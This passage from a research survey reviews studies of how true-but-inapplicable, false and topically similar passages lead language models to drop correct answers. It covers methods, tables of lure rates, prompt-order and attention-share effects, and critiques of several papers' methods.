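| Answer-skewed search, reranked | 35.1% | 2.7% |
| Written: negation | 27.2% | 9.3% |
| Written: uncertain statement | 24.3% | 9.1% |
| Answer-skewed search | 21.5% | 2.1% |
| Written: hypothetical | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| Written: related topic | 12.4% | 3.6% |

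Reranked search is the best single source of distracting passages, and it requires no invented text. But for 48% of questions, some other method found a more distracting passage. Negations and uncertain statements were the most distracting, with no tie, slightly more often than reranked search results were, so a tester looking for a model's worst failures should include them. Passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, and reranking made the top results more distracting. Better search engines may therefore supply passages that are more distracting when they fail to find the answer.

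Amiraz and colleagues computed the scores on seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and compared the rankings. The rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.47 to 0.76. They conclude that the effect is intrinsic to the passage and doesn't depend much on the model, but these correlations only partly support that. One passage, about a popular misconception over which film first featured a Willie Nelson song, scored 0.97 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. A passage that distracts one model is a good candidate for testing another, but its score needs to be computed again on the new model.

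To check that the score predicts wrong answers, they put a gold passage in the prompt with either a weak distractor (scoring below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). They averaged the results over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Accuracy with gold passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
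| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors hurt every model's performance more than weak ones did, and even the largest model lost about 6 points. Some of the hard ones are ordinary encyclopedia text. For example, on the question of when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), a Wikipedia passage about a later dubbed version scored 1.0 on all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B answered "September 29, 2007" even though the gold passage was in the prompt. The researchers also used hard distractors to train more robust models.

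The score is a good way to find candidates, but it can't replace a before-and-after test, because the correct answer was in the prompt throughout this check. A tester who keeps only high-scoring passages is measuring something close to the worst case, and should also report results for randomly chosen passages. Commercial models often return text without probabilities, a limitation that *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) acknowledges for its own related method. The tester can then estimate the score by sampling. If 17 of 20 replies at a temperature of 1 are something other than "NO-RESPONSE", the score is about 0.85.

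### Mistakes that spoil a test

A passage that seems out of scope may still answer the question. The California Department of Industrial Relations' press release *California's Minimum Wage Increases to $10 per Hour* (2015) is about the 2016 rate, but it also mentions the July 2014 increase to $9, from which a reader can work out the rate in January 2015. The department's official table has the same problem because its row for 2016 lists the old rate beside the new one. If supposedly out-of-scope passages lead the model to answer correctly many questions that it can't answer alone, the passages contain the answers.

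An ambiguous question has more than one right answer. California's minimum wage in 2014 was $8.00 through June and $9.00 afterward, so a model that switches from one to the other after reading a passage has made no error. Closed-book answers to an ambiguous question usually split between two values, across samples or models, which is a sign of the ambiguity.

Sometimes the lure is also correct. From January 1, 2017, California's minimum wage was $10.50 an hour for employers with 26 or more workers and $10.00 for smaller ones. If the question asks for the minimum wage on that date and the passage gives the 2016 rate of $10.00, the lure is correct for small employers. Strong models will then often choose it even without the passage.

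Wang and colleagues had two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, screen 1,100 draft questions for faults of this kind. At least one model flagged 266, but both flagged only 91, so a single model would have missed many. A human reviewer then cleared 155 of the 266, which suggests that the models are better at spotting possible faults than at confirming them. Neither model flagged any of the 400 minimum-wage questions, which came from dated records. The worst group asked about conditions, such as a film's digital release rather than its release on disc, and only 25 of its 100 drafts were kept.

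A tester who collected closed-book answers in one format and the later answers in another could also mistake the effect of the format for the effect of a passage. Wu and colleagues gave Llama2-7B three related passages together with a text containing its own remembered answer. The model switched to the suggested answer 42.4% of the time in multiple-choice questions and 14.1% of the time when it answered in its own words.

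A format effect shows up as a similar drop in accuracy whatever the passage contains. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested small models on questions they had answered correctly once without a passage. Qwen2.5-7B kept 48.8% of its correct answers when given ordinary search results, and 58.4% even when the passage contained the answer. For two smaller Qwen models, the difference between the two kinds of passage was not statistically significant. Pandey concludes that the mere presence of text lowers accuracy.

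The experiment can't quite establish that, because Pandey chose passages that contained the words of the correct answer, which doesn't guarantee that they answered the question. The scoring also required an exact match, so some correct but wordy replies counted as errors. The default prompt told the model to answer from the context, but rewording it on the 3B model didn't restore accuracy to its level without passages. By contrast, Wang and colleagues tested larger models and kept the format the same with and without the gold passage. After a gold passage that contained a single claim, those models chose the correct option 98.7% of the time. A tester who sees losses like Pandey's should first run the gold passage and the neutral filler as controls, with identical instructions, answer format and scoring, and count only the errors beyond those in both controls as an effect of misleading content.

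## Running the test with true statements that do not answer the question

*MisleadQA* (Wang et al., October 2026) compares how often a model abandons a correct answer when given a true passage that does not answer the question and when given a matching false passage.

### How the test works

The test has 959 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 400 ask for a US state's minimum wage on a given date and come from FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Another 367 come from SituatedQA, a collection of questions whose answers depend on time or place. The other 192 use AmbigDocs, a set of Wikipedia passages about different things that share a name.

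One example asks who was prime minister of India on February 10, 2012. The gold passage correctly names Manmohan Singh. The out-of-scope passage correctly says that Atal Bihari Vajpayee held the office in 2002, while the false passage says that he held it on February 10, 2012. Vajpayee is therefore the wrong answer that either passage could lead the model to choose. The other options are two more prime ministers and "Insufficient information", which lets the model abstain.

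Each model answers every question eight times: without a passage, with each of the three passages alone, and with the gold passage plus one of the misleading ones, in both orders. The prompt gives the question, then the options, then any passages, and contains no instructions for using the passages. The software allows only the letters A to E, so the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability.

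The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-13B. Qwen3 can reason at length before it answers, but the researchers turned this off. The models gave 46,032 answers in all.

The main measure is

lure rate = questions on which the model picks the lure when given the passage ÷ questions it answers correctly without a passage

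Llama-3.1-8B answered 445 of the 959 questions correctly without a passage. With the out-of-scope passage, it picked the lure on 116 of those 445, a lure rate of 26.1%. With the false passage, it picked the lure on 346, or 77.8%.

Llama kept its correct answer on only 264 of the 445 questions after an out-of-scope passage. It chose the lure on 116 and lost the correct answer on another 65, where it abstained or chose a different wrong option. Because an abstention loses a correct answer without giving a false one, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, lures and abstentions together.

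A different measure applies when the gold passage is also in the prompt:

residual lure rate = (lures picked with the gold passage first + lures picked with it second) ÷ (2 × number of questions)

The residual lure rate counts only questions that the model answers correctly both without a passage and with the gold passage alone. For Llama, these are the same 445 questions. Llama picked the false passage's lure 25 times when the gold passage came first and 137 times when it came second, so its residual lure rate is 162/890, or 18.2%.

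### Results for the six models

| Model | Correct without a passage | Lure rate, out-of-scope | Lure rate, false | Residual lure rate, out-of-scope | Residual lure rate, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 388 | 18.3% | 63.7% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 454 | 17.4% | 70.9% | 0.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 512 | 24.6% | 85.4% | 0.8% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 445 | 26.1% | 77.8% | 0.1% | 18.2% |
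| Gemma-3-12B | 494 | 16.4% | 77.9% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 463 | 72.8% | 76.7% | 2.4% | 18.7% |
| Mean | | 29.3% | 75.4% | 0.9% | 21.0% |

After reading a true statement that doesn't apply to the question, models switch to the lure on an average of 29.3% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 75.4% after a false statement. Larger models aren't more resistant. Among the Qwen3 models, the largest initially answers the most questions correctly, but false passages also turn the largest share of its correct answers into wrong ones.

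The out-of-scope passages must be steering the models to the lure, even if some of the correct answers they displaced were only guesses. If the models were simply guessing again because the prompt had changed, they should often choose the two wrong options that no passage mentions. Without a passage, they chose the lure on 22.6% of all 959 questions and one of those two options on 20.7%. After an out-of-scope passage, on the questions they had answered correctly, they chose the lure 29.3% of the time and one of the other two only 1.7%.

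Adding the gold passage almost eliminates the errors from out-of-scope passages but leaves many of those from false ones. The out-of-scope passage is consistent with the gold passage, since India can have different prime ministers in 2002 and 2012, and only the gold passage gives the date in the question. The false passage gives the same date as the gold passage and contradicts it. Nothing in the text shows which is right, so the model can rely only on its own knowledge.

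### Why the order of the passages matters

The residual lure rate for false passages averages 21.0%, but it depends heavily on passage order. The models choose the lure on 3.9% of questions when the gold passage comes first and on 38.1% when the false passage comes first. All six models show this effect, and it is largest in Qwen3-14B, where the rate rises from 0.4% to 51.5%. Order hardly matters for out-of-scope passages (0.5% against 1.4%).

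This could be due to primacy, a tendency to give more weight to whatever comes first, or to closeness to the question. The question and options come before the passages in this prompt, so the first passage is also closest to the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their layout can't separate the two explanations. Putting the question after both passages would help, because primacy would still favor the first passage while closeness to the question would favor the second.

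Other experiments conflict on whether models favor earlier or later text. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document for and one against their initial answer to a disputed yes-or-no question. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer when the supporting document came first. That prompt also put the question before the documents, so it has the same problem. Two other studies found a preference for later text. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), which gives models contradictory sources of differing reliability, GPT-4o often trusted the last source more. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models were generally better at following the most recent evidence when it came later in the prompt.

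The layout of the prompt affects the results. *Mixing Matters* (2026) includes a small experiment on state-space models, which process text without the attention heads described earlier. Repeating the question before and after the documents raised the advantage of evidence at the start from zero to about 10 percentage points. In attention-based models, a different prompt template cut that advantage from 7 points to less than 1. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) accounts for this by including both question-first and passage-first prompts, a sensible precaution for any test of this kind.

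Adding text between a false statement and the question can also make a model either more or less likely to follow the statement. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) placed a false statement about a country's capital before a question about that capital, then inserted neutral text about plant cells between them. With 128 tokens of this text, Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. In some newer models the rate fell instead, by up to 28 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and up to 39 in Mistral's Ministral-3 family. An order effect measured on one model and one template may therefore not carry over to others.

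MisleadQA also puts the answer options before the passage. Attention heads only attend to earlier text, so the model processes the options without information from the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, and that longer passages made the problem worse. This order can't have mattered much for MisleadQA's short gold passages, since the models almost always answered correctly when given only one. It could still affect how they choose between two passages that disagree.

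Search systems usually list their highest-ranked passage first, so Wang and colleagues warn that a false passage at the top could keep its influence even when a correct one follows. The danger may be smaller when a prompt has many passages. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten search results for over 60% of questions. Both useful and distracting passages appeared in the positions a model favors, so position had only a marginal effect overall, and arranging passages to suit the model's preferences worked no better than shuffling them.

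### Whether models notice the mismatch

A model might choose the lure because it fails to notice that the passage is about another year or place. Wang and colleagues checked this on 200 of the questions. In separate requests, they showed each model a question and one passage and asked whether the passage was about the same entity, time and place as the question, regardless of whether the passage was true. The models could also answer that they couldn't tell.

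The models correctly classified every gold passage and 96% of the false ones as applicable. They classified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as inapplicable, even though each one states its scope. The table also shows how the same model answered the question with that passage in the prompt, counting only questions it had answered correctly without a passage.

| Model | Out-of-scope passages recognized, out of 200 | Lure chosen although the model recognized the mismatch |
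|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 4 of 58 (7%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 179 | 10 of 91 (11%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 91 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 6 of 32 (19%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 194 | 13 of 99 (13%) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 108 | 38 of 61 (62%) |

The last column averages 20.3%, compared with 66.1% when a model had judged the passage applicable. Models therefore err less often when they recognize the mismatch, but they still err. Excluding OLMo-2-13B lowers the 20.3% to about 12% across the other five models. The 66.1% is also uncertain because some models' groups are very small, and Gemma's has only one question.

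Failure to spot the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Gemma recognized 97% of the out-of-scope passages, and 13 of its 14 lures came on questions where it had recognized the mismatch. But the judgments and the answers came from separate requests, so the experiment can't show whether Gemma detected the mismatch while answering. A model may compare two dates only when asked to. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the lure rate, though mostly because they abstained more.

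### How far to trust the 29% figure

OLMo-2-13B is an outlier because it follows true but inapplicable statements almost as often as false ones. Excluding it lowers the mean lure rate for out-of-scope passages from 29.3% to 20.6% but barely changes the rate for false passages.

The figure also depends on the mix of questions. The table compares the five groups, averaged over the six models. The second column shows the share of questions in each group that were answered correctly.

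| Questions | Correct without a passage | Lure rate, out-of-scope | Lure rate, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA, passage about another place | 80% | 7.6% | 37.3% |
| SituatedQA, passage about another time | 49% | 28.0% | 82.5% |
| Minimum wage, passage about another date | 44% | 35.9% | 98.5% |
| Minimum wage, passage about another state | 39% | 31.0% | 99.6% |
| AmbigDocs, passage about a namesake | 30% | 73.6% | 94.7% |

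Out-of-scope passages do the least damage on the groups of questions that the models answer most accurately to begin with. In the last group, the models answer 30% of questions correctly, little better than the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four substantive options. Many of the correct answers lost in that group were therefore probably lucky guesses, and if a model hasn't learned a township's population, the only number in the passage is a somewhat reasonable answer. The groups also differ in wording and source, so differences in knowledge may not explain the whole pattern.

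Wang and colleagues' check with three option orders supports the same conclusion. When they applied it to the 200-question sample, about 62% of the previously correct answers passed. On the questions that passed, the lure rate averaged over the three orders was 17.6% for out-of-scope passages and 57.9% for false ones, compared with 27.7% and 71.1% in the sample before the check. Without OLMo-2-13B, the rate for out-of-scope passages was 9.5%.

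A lure rate near 10% is therefore a better estimate than 29% for a typical model in this group and a fact it reliably gets right. This estimate is rough because only 45 to 68 questions per model passed the stricter rule. The researchers didn't repeat the check with the gold passage present, so the 38.1% and 3.9% figures still include answers that the models may have guessed.

The 46-point gap between true and false passages is more robust, with a confidence interval of 42 to 50. Treating all the minimum-wage questions as one related group, along with other questions that share sources, widens the interval to 30 to 57, still far from zero.

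Requiring the model to answer with a single letter may exaggerate the problem. In ordinary use, a model can reply that the passage gives the 2016 rate while the question is about 2015, and it may correct itself as it writes that sentence. But Wang and colleagues point out that their passages are single claims that state the date or place outright. Real documents may leave these implicit, which makes the mismatch harder to see.

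The biggest gap is in the choice of models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the questions but didn't test either, and they tested no model that reasons before answering. The results show that small and medium-sized open models fail in this way, but reveal little about how often the leading models of late 2026 do.

### True hints that mislead, in two languages

Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested larger and proprietary models in *TruthTrap*, though all are now fairly old. Their 1,000 questions about Iran, in Farsi and in English translation, cover ten subjects from food to religion. Each question has four options and comes with two true statements: an explanation that supports the correct answer and a hint that doesn't answer the question.

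One question is which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. According to the explanation, she was a Swiss student named Josephine, whom he married in 1914. The hint is that he married a German student in 1931. It omits that this was his second marriage, and Germany is one of the options.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted 2,250 questions from Farsi Wikipedia pages. Two native Farsi speakers checked the drafts against those pages, cut them to 1,000, and rewrote any hints that were too vague to mislead. For example, for a question about which province has the largest area of saffron fields, they replaced a speculative remark about South Khorasan with the statement that saffron originated in a county there. The hints are therefore more misleading than an average sentence on the same page.

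Nine models answered each question with no added statement, with the explanation, and with the hint. The table leaves out GPT-4o's Farsi accuracy without a hint because the published figure is probably a copying error. It is identical to the model's English accuracy with a hint.

| Model | English, no hint | English, hint | English, chose hinted option | Farsi, no hint | Farsi, hint | Farsi, chose hinted option |
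|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 58% | 25% | 68% | 62% | 30% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 44% | 42% | – | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 26% | 64% | 61% | 34% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 17% | 77% | 58% | 24% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 47% | 22% | 66% | 42% | 18% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 19% | 67% | 50% | 22% | 66% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 45% | 19% | 69% | 43% | 18% | 72% |
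| Command R7B | 37% | 16% | 71% | 36% | 17% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 16% | 70% | 41% | 13% | 75% |

In English, average accuracy fell from 48% to 23%, while the share of answers that matched the hinted option rose from 23% to about two-thirds. DeepSeek-V3 matched the hinted option most often, at 77%. In Farsi, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points across the eight models with usable figures. GPT-4o was least affected by the hints, but its accuracy still fell 13 points in English. The explanation, by contrast, raised average accuracy to about 97% in both languages.

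The 77% figure isn't a lure rate as defined above, because Shafiei and colleagues didn't first select questions that each model could answer. DeepSeek-V3 chose the hinted option 21% of the time even without the hint. The models also had no way to abstain, so one that couldn't answer a question still had to choose an option, with only the hint to go on.

The accuracy figures still set a minimum for the number of context-induced false answers. For average accuracy in English to fall from 48% to 23%, at least 25 of every 48 correct answers must turn wrong, which is just over half. Some of those 48 were lucky guesses. If a model picks at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, 48% accuracy means that it knows about 31 of every 100 answers. Even if the model knew every answer that stayed correct with the hint, it must have lost about 8 of those 31 known answers, or roughly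 a quarter.

Shafiei and colleagues also showed the models each hint alone and asked whether it was true, false or uncertain. All the hints were true, but on average the models called only 50% of them true in Farsi and 41% in English. (The paper prints an English average of 45%, which doesn't match its figures for the individual models.) Most of the other replies in English were "uncertain". Mistral Small 3.1 called 11% of the English hints true and 85% uncertain, yet it chose the hinted option 69% of the time when the prompt included a hint.

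In English, adding a hint changed the models' answers on about half of the questions whose hints they had called uncertain, compared with 38% of those whose hints they had called true. This is probably because a model unfamiliar with the fact in the hint is also unfamiliar with the answer, so it has less knowledge to weigh against the hint.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that adding a true statement can move a model from a correct answer to one particular wrong one. Nearly all the errors disappeared in both studies when the only added statement answered the question, so the models can evidently read and use a short passage. In both, a model's assessment of a statement in a separate request poorly predicted whether it would follow that statement. Wang and colleagues asked whether the statement applied to the question, while Shafiei and colleagues asked whether it was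 true.

The studies differ on how well a correct passage protects against a misleading one. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B. In *MisleadQA*, the model gave the lure as its answer once in 890 answers when it saw an out-of-scope passage alongside the gold passage. In *TruthTrap*, its English accuracy was 93% with the explanation alone but 57% with both the explanation and the hint. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o scored over 98% with both.

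Part of the difference comes from how the questions were selected, since *MisleadQA*'s figure covers only questions that Llama could already answer. The wording of the statements probably matters too. A sentence that says Vajpayee was in office in 2002 shows the reader that it doesn't apply to 2012. The hint about Jamalzadeh's marriage in 1931 doesn't say that it was his second, so the model has to work that out by comparing the hint with the explanation.

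## Testing long documents, chat histories and reasoning models

The passages in *MisleadQA* and *TruthTrap* are a sentence or two long. In everyday use, the text before a question may be ten web pages or an hour of conversation, and the model may reason or use tools before it answers. Going straight from short passages to these prompts would change the number of passages, their length, their resemblance to the question and their place in the conversation at once, so it is safer to vary one at a time.

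Long-document tests also differ in where the right answer is. In some, the prompt contains only unhelpful text and the model has to answer from memory. In most, the prompt also includes a passage with the right answer, which the model has to find. Failing to find that passage is a different fault from abandoning a remembered answer, and a test can't distinguish the two unless it also records how the model answers without any documents.

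### Whole documents in place of sentences

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes a test of the model's memory. The developers showed the model four solved questions and then a new one, with and without documents. In the version with documents, each solved question came with documents containing its answer, but the new question came with related documents that did not contain its answer. Accuracy was 30–40% lower in this version (10% lower after further training on such cases). The model had already improved on standard long-context benchmarks, so those benchmarks had not revealed the weakness. Part of the loss may come from the solved examples, which teach the model to expect the answer in the documents.

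A model that loses a correct answer when context is added may abstain rather than give a false one. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), Marwah, Garimella and colleagues put one Wikipedia paragraph before 500 trivia questions and told five small models to say "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Abstentions rose from 7% to 81% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to almost 100% in Qwen2.5-3B. Model families may also differ in how often they abstain. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models on long inputs, some containing wrong statements that resembled the right answer. According to The Decoder, Claude models often refused to answer, while GPT models tended to give plausible wrong answers.

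Some researchers compare answers before and after adding text. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models on questions about public companies and measures the share of correct answers that become wrong when irrelevant text is added.

### The results of *Lost in the Noise*

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues ran seven reasoning models on eleven sets of tasks, with 2,766 examples in each of four settings:

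- the task alone;
- the task with an irrelevant random document;
- the task with an irrelevant chat history, drawn from a collection of chatbot conversations;
- the task with a hard negative, a text that a language model wrote to suit the particular task without helping to solve it.

The table gives each model's average score on the task alone and the relative drop in the other settings.

| Model | Task alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
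|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% |

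These averages exaggerate the damage because they are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down. With hard negatives, the last model scored 0.8 on one customer-service task, which accounts for much of its 80.6% drop. Using an ordinary average, its drop is about 45%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's is 29% instead of 38.3%.

The averages also mix very different abilities. Five of the eleven sets test social bias, the model's statements about itself, or customer service with tools. Three (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue) ask factual questions that systems usually answer with retrieved documents. The remaining three test reasoning with puzzles, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The next table shows ordinary averages for the factual and reasoning sets.

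| Model | Factual: alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative | Reasoning: alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 77 | 78 | 45 | 81 | 73 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 74 | 68 | 67 | 45 | 68 | 62 | 63 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70 | 54 | 63 | 57 | 71 | 66 | 66 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74 | 67 | 65 | 58 | 75 | 69 | 67 | 66 |
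| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 65 | 58 | 60 | 31 | 54 | 43 | 47 | 42 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66 | 58 | 55 | 26 | 61 | 42 | 47 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56 | 49 | 47 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Mean | 69 | 62 | 62 | 40 | 63 | 53 | 55 | 50 |

Irrelevant text lowered scores by 7 to 9 points on both factual and reasoning tasks. Hard negatives lowered them by 29 points on the factual sets but only 13 on the reasoning sets. Random documents barely changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores on factual questions, but hard negatives cut its score from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG and from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue, both of which require combining several facts. On SealQA, its score fell by less than two points.

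These scores are not lure rates, because Lee and colleagues did not first select questions that each model could answer. They checked that the hard negatives didn't help answer the questions, but this doesn't guarantee that the texts were true, so false statements may have caused some of the drop in scores. They also attribute Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on the social-bias test to random text, but their table lists the lower score under hard negatives. The model scored 90.0% with random documents.

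### Why similar text can hurt more than long text

An attention head gives each earlier item a score and turns the scores into shares with softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the head needs one item with score s, and n competing items each score δ lower. The needed item's share of the attention is

share = exp(s) ÷ (exp(s) + n × exp(s − δ)) = 1 ÷ (1 + n × e^(−δ))

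With 100 competitors and a lead of 5, the share is 0.60. With 10 competitors and a lead of 1, it is 0.21. At a lead of 5, it would take about 546 competitors to lower the share that far.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured such leads in Llama-3.1-8B, using the small group of heads that retrieve information from the prompt. The gold passage's score was 7 to 10 above that of repeated filler sentences, but only 2 to 3 above that of Wikipedia passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. Take leads of 8.5 and 2.5, and a prompt with 1,000 passages besides the gold one, or roughly 128,000 tokens:

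| Topical passages among the 1,000 | Share left for the gold passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

The first hundred topical passages caused nearly 90% of the fall. Accuracy followed the same pattern, but less sharply. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, replacing the first tenth of the filler with topical passages caused 58% of the total loss.

Competitors in real prompts don't all have the same score, and the highest-scoring one matters most. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) assume that the scores vary randomly with standard deviation σ. They prove that, when the number of competitors n is large, the needed item's score must exceed the competitors' average by roughly σ√(2 ln n) for the model to stay accurate. That is 3.0σ for 100 competitors and 4.3σ for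 10,000. Adding text that the head does not confuse with the answer barely increases the effective n.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the idea on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an invented fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended by asking for the code. When the rest of the prompt was neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. When statements in the same form as the fact replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. At 32,000 tokens, the competing statements typically reduced the probability of the right code by a factor of more than 100, while a filler of random numbers changed it by less than 1%.

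Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right 97–100% of the time without such a contradiction and 25–52% of the time with at least one. Statements about other objects made little difference. The contradictions correspond to false passages, and the statements about other objects to out-of-scope ones. The result therefore matches *MisleadQA*, where a gold passage protected models much better from out-of-scope passages than from false ones. But every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the sharp drop in accuracy in longer prompts can't be used to judge the effect of out-of-scope statements alone.

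In retrieval heads, the share of attention on the needed fact fell from 0.51–0.77 when the prompt contained nothing else to 0.17–0.31 when it also contained competing statements. Qwen2.5-1.5B began to fail much more often when the share dropped below about 0.35, which is between the 0.60 and 0.21 calculated above. Over 126,473 trials, a model's attention share accounted for 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, and prompt length accounted for 2–8%. Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers, so this is a correlation.

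Length by itself still lowers accuracy. Liu found that padding with blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam from 59% to 36% at 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues started with prompts of 131,000 tokens and removed either the topical passages or the random ones. Both methods improved accuracy about equally until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens. If random passages attract as little attention as filler, the formula predicts almost no benefit from removing them while topical ones remain, so it must leave out some of the harm that long prompts do.

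The effects are smaller in newer models reading real documents. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) took 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. Some of the added documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer. Others were random documents from other questions' sets, which kept the lengths similar.

| Model | Source alone | Two random | Two similar | Four random | Four similar |
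|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Similar documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score 3 to 4 points more than random ones did, a statistically significant difference when both sizes are combined. Gemini barely changed. Luo and colleagues ran each condition only once. They also counted refusals as errors, so the table can't show how many of the lost answers became false answers rather than refusals.

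Attention shares explain how a model misses an answer that is in the prompt. When the prompt has no gold passage, the right answer is in the model's weights and those heads have nothing to retrieve, so the formula can't explain why an unhelpful passage stops the model from recalling a fact it knows.

### Text added over a conversation

In a chat, unhelpful text can build up turn by turn. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, tried to measure the effect in six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked questions designed to invite common misconceptions, first with no added text and then over 15 rounds, adding one snippet each round. They ran one series with relevant snippets, which were mostly accurate but contained a few subtle errors, and another with irrelevant snippets.

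Every model's reported error rate reached 100% by the fifth round with irrelevant snippets and ended at about 90% with relevant ones. Wei and colleagues also report that the models' attention patterns changed quickly and then settled, and conclude that errors become "locked" and hard to correct.

The data do not support such strong conclusions. Error rates were already between 78% and 96% after one snippet, which leaves little room for a rise. The scoring marks an answer as false if it names anything absent from the reference answers, so a longer answer is more likely to fail even if it is true. All the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests the test used about 50 questions rather than the full set of 817. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3-8B have identical scores on every measure of error and text quality in rounds 7 and 15, which is very unlikely for two different models. The paper also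 describes the irrelevant snippets as misleading in one place and as factual but unrelated in another.

The difference in prompt length is a simpler explanation for the supposed locking of attention. Wei and colleagues compare attention over the short original prompt with attention over the lengthened one, using a measure with a maximum of 0.693. Two prompts of very different lengths will score close to that maximum whether or not the model's answer has changed. The score was already about 0.67 to 0.68 after one snippet and ended near 0.69.

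There is better evidence on how the apparent source of the text affects a model's answers. Chat models receive a conversation with each turn labeled as the user's or the assistant's. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, put the same false passage in either a user turn or an assistant turn and compared the lure rates. Five of the six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, followed the passage more often when it came from the user, and Qwen2.5-7B was the exception.

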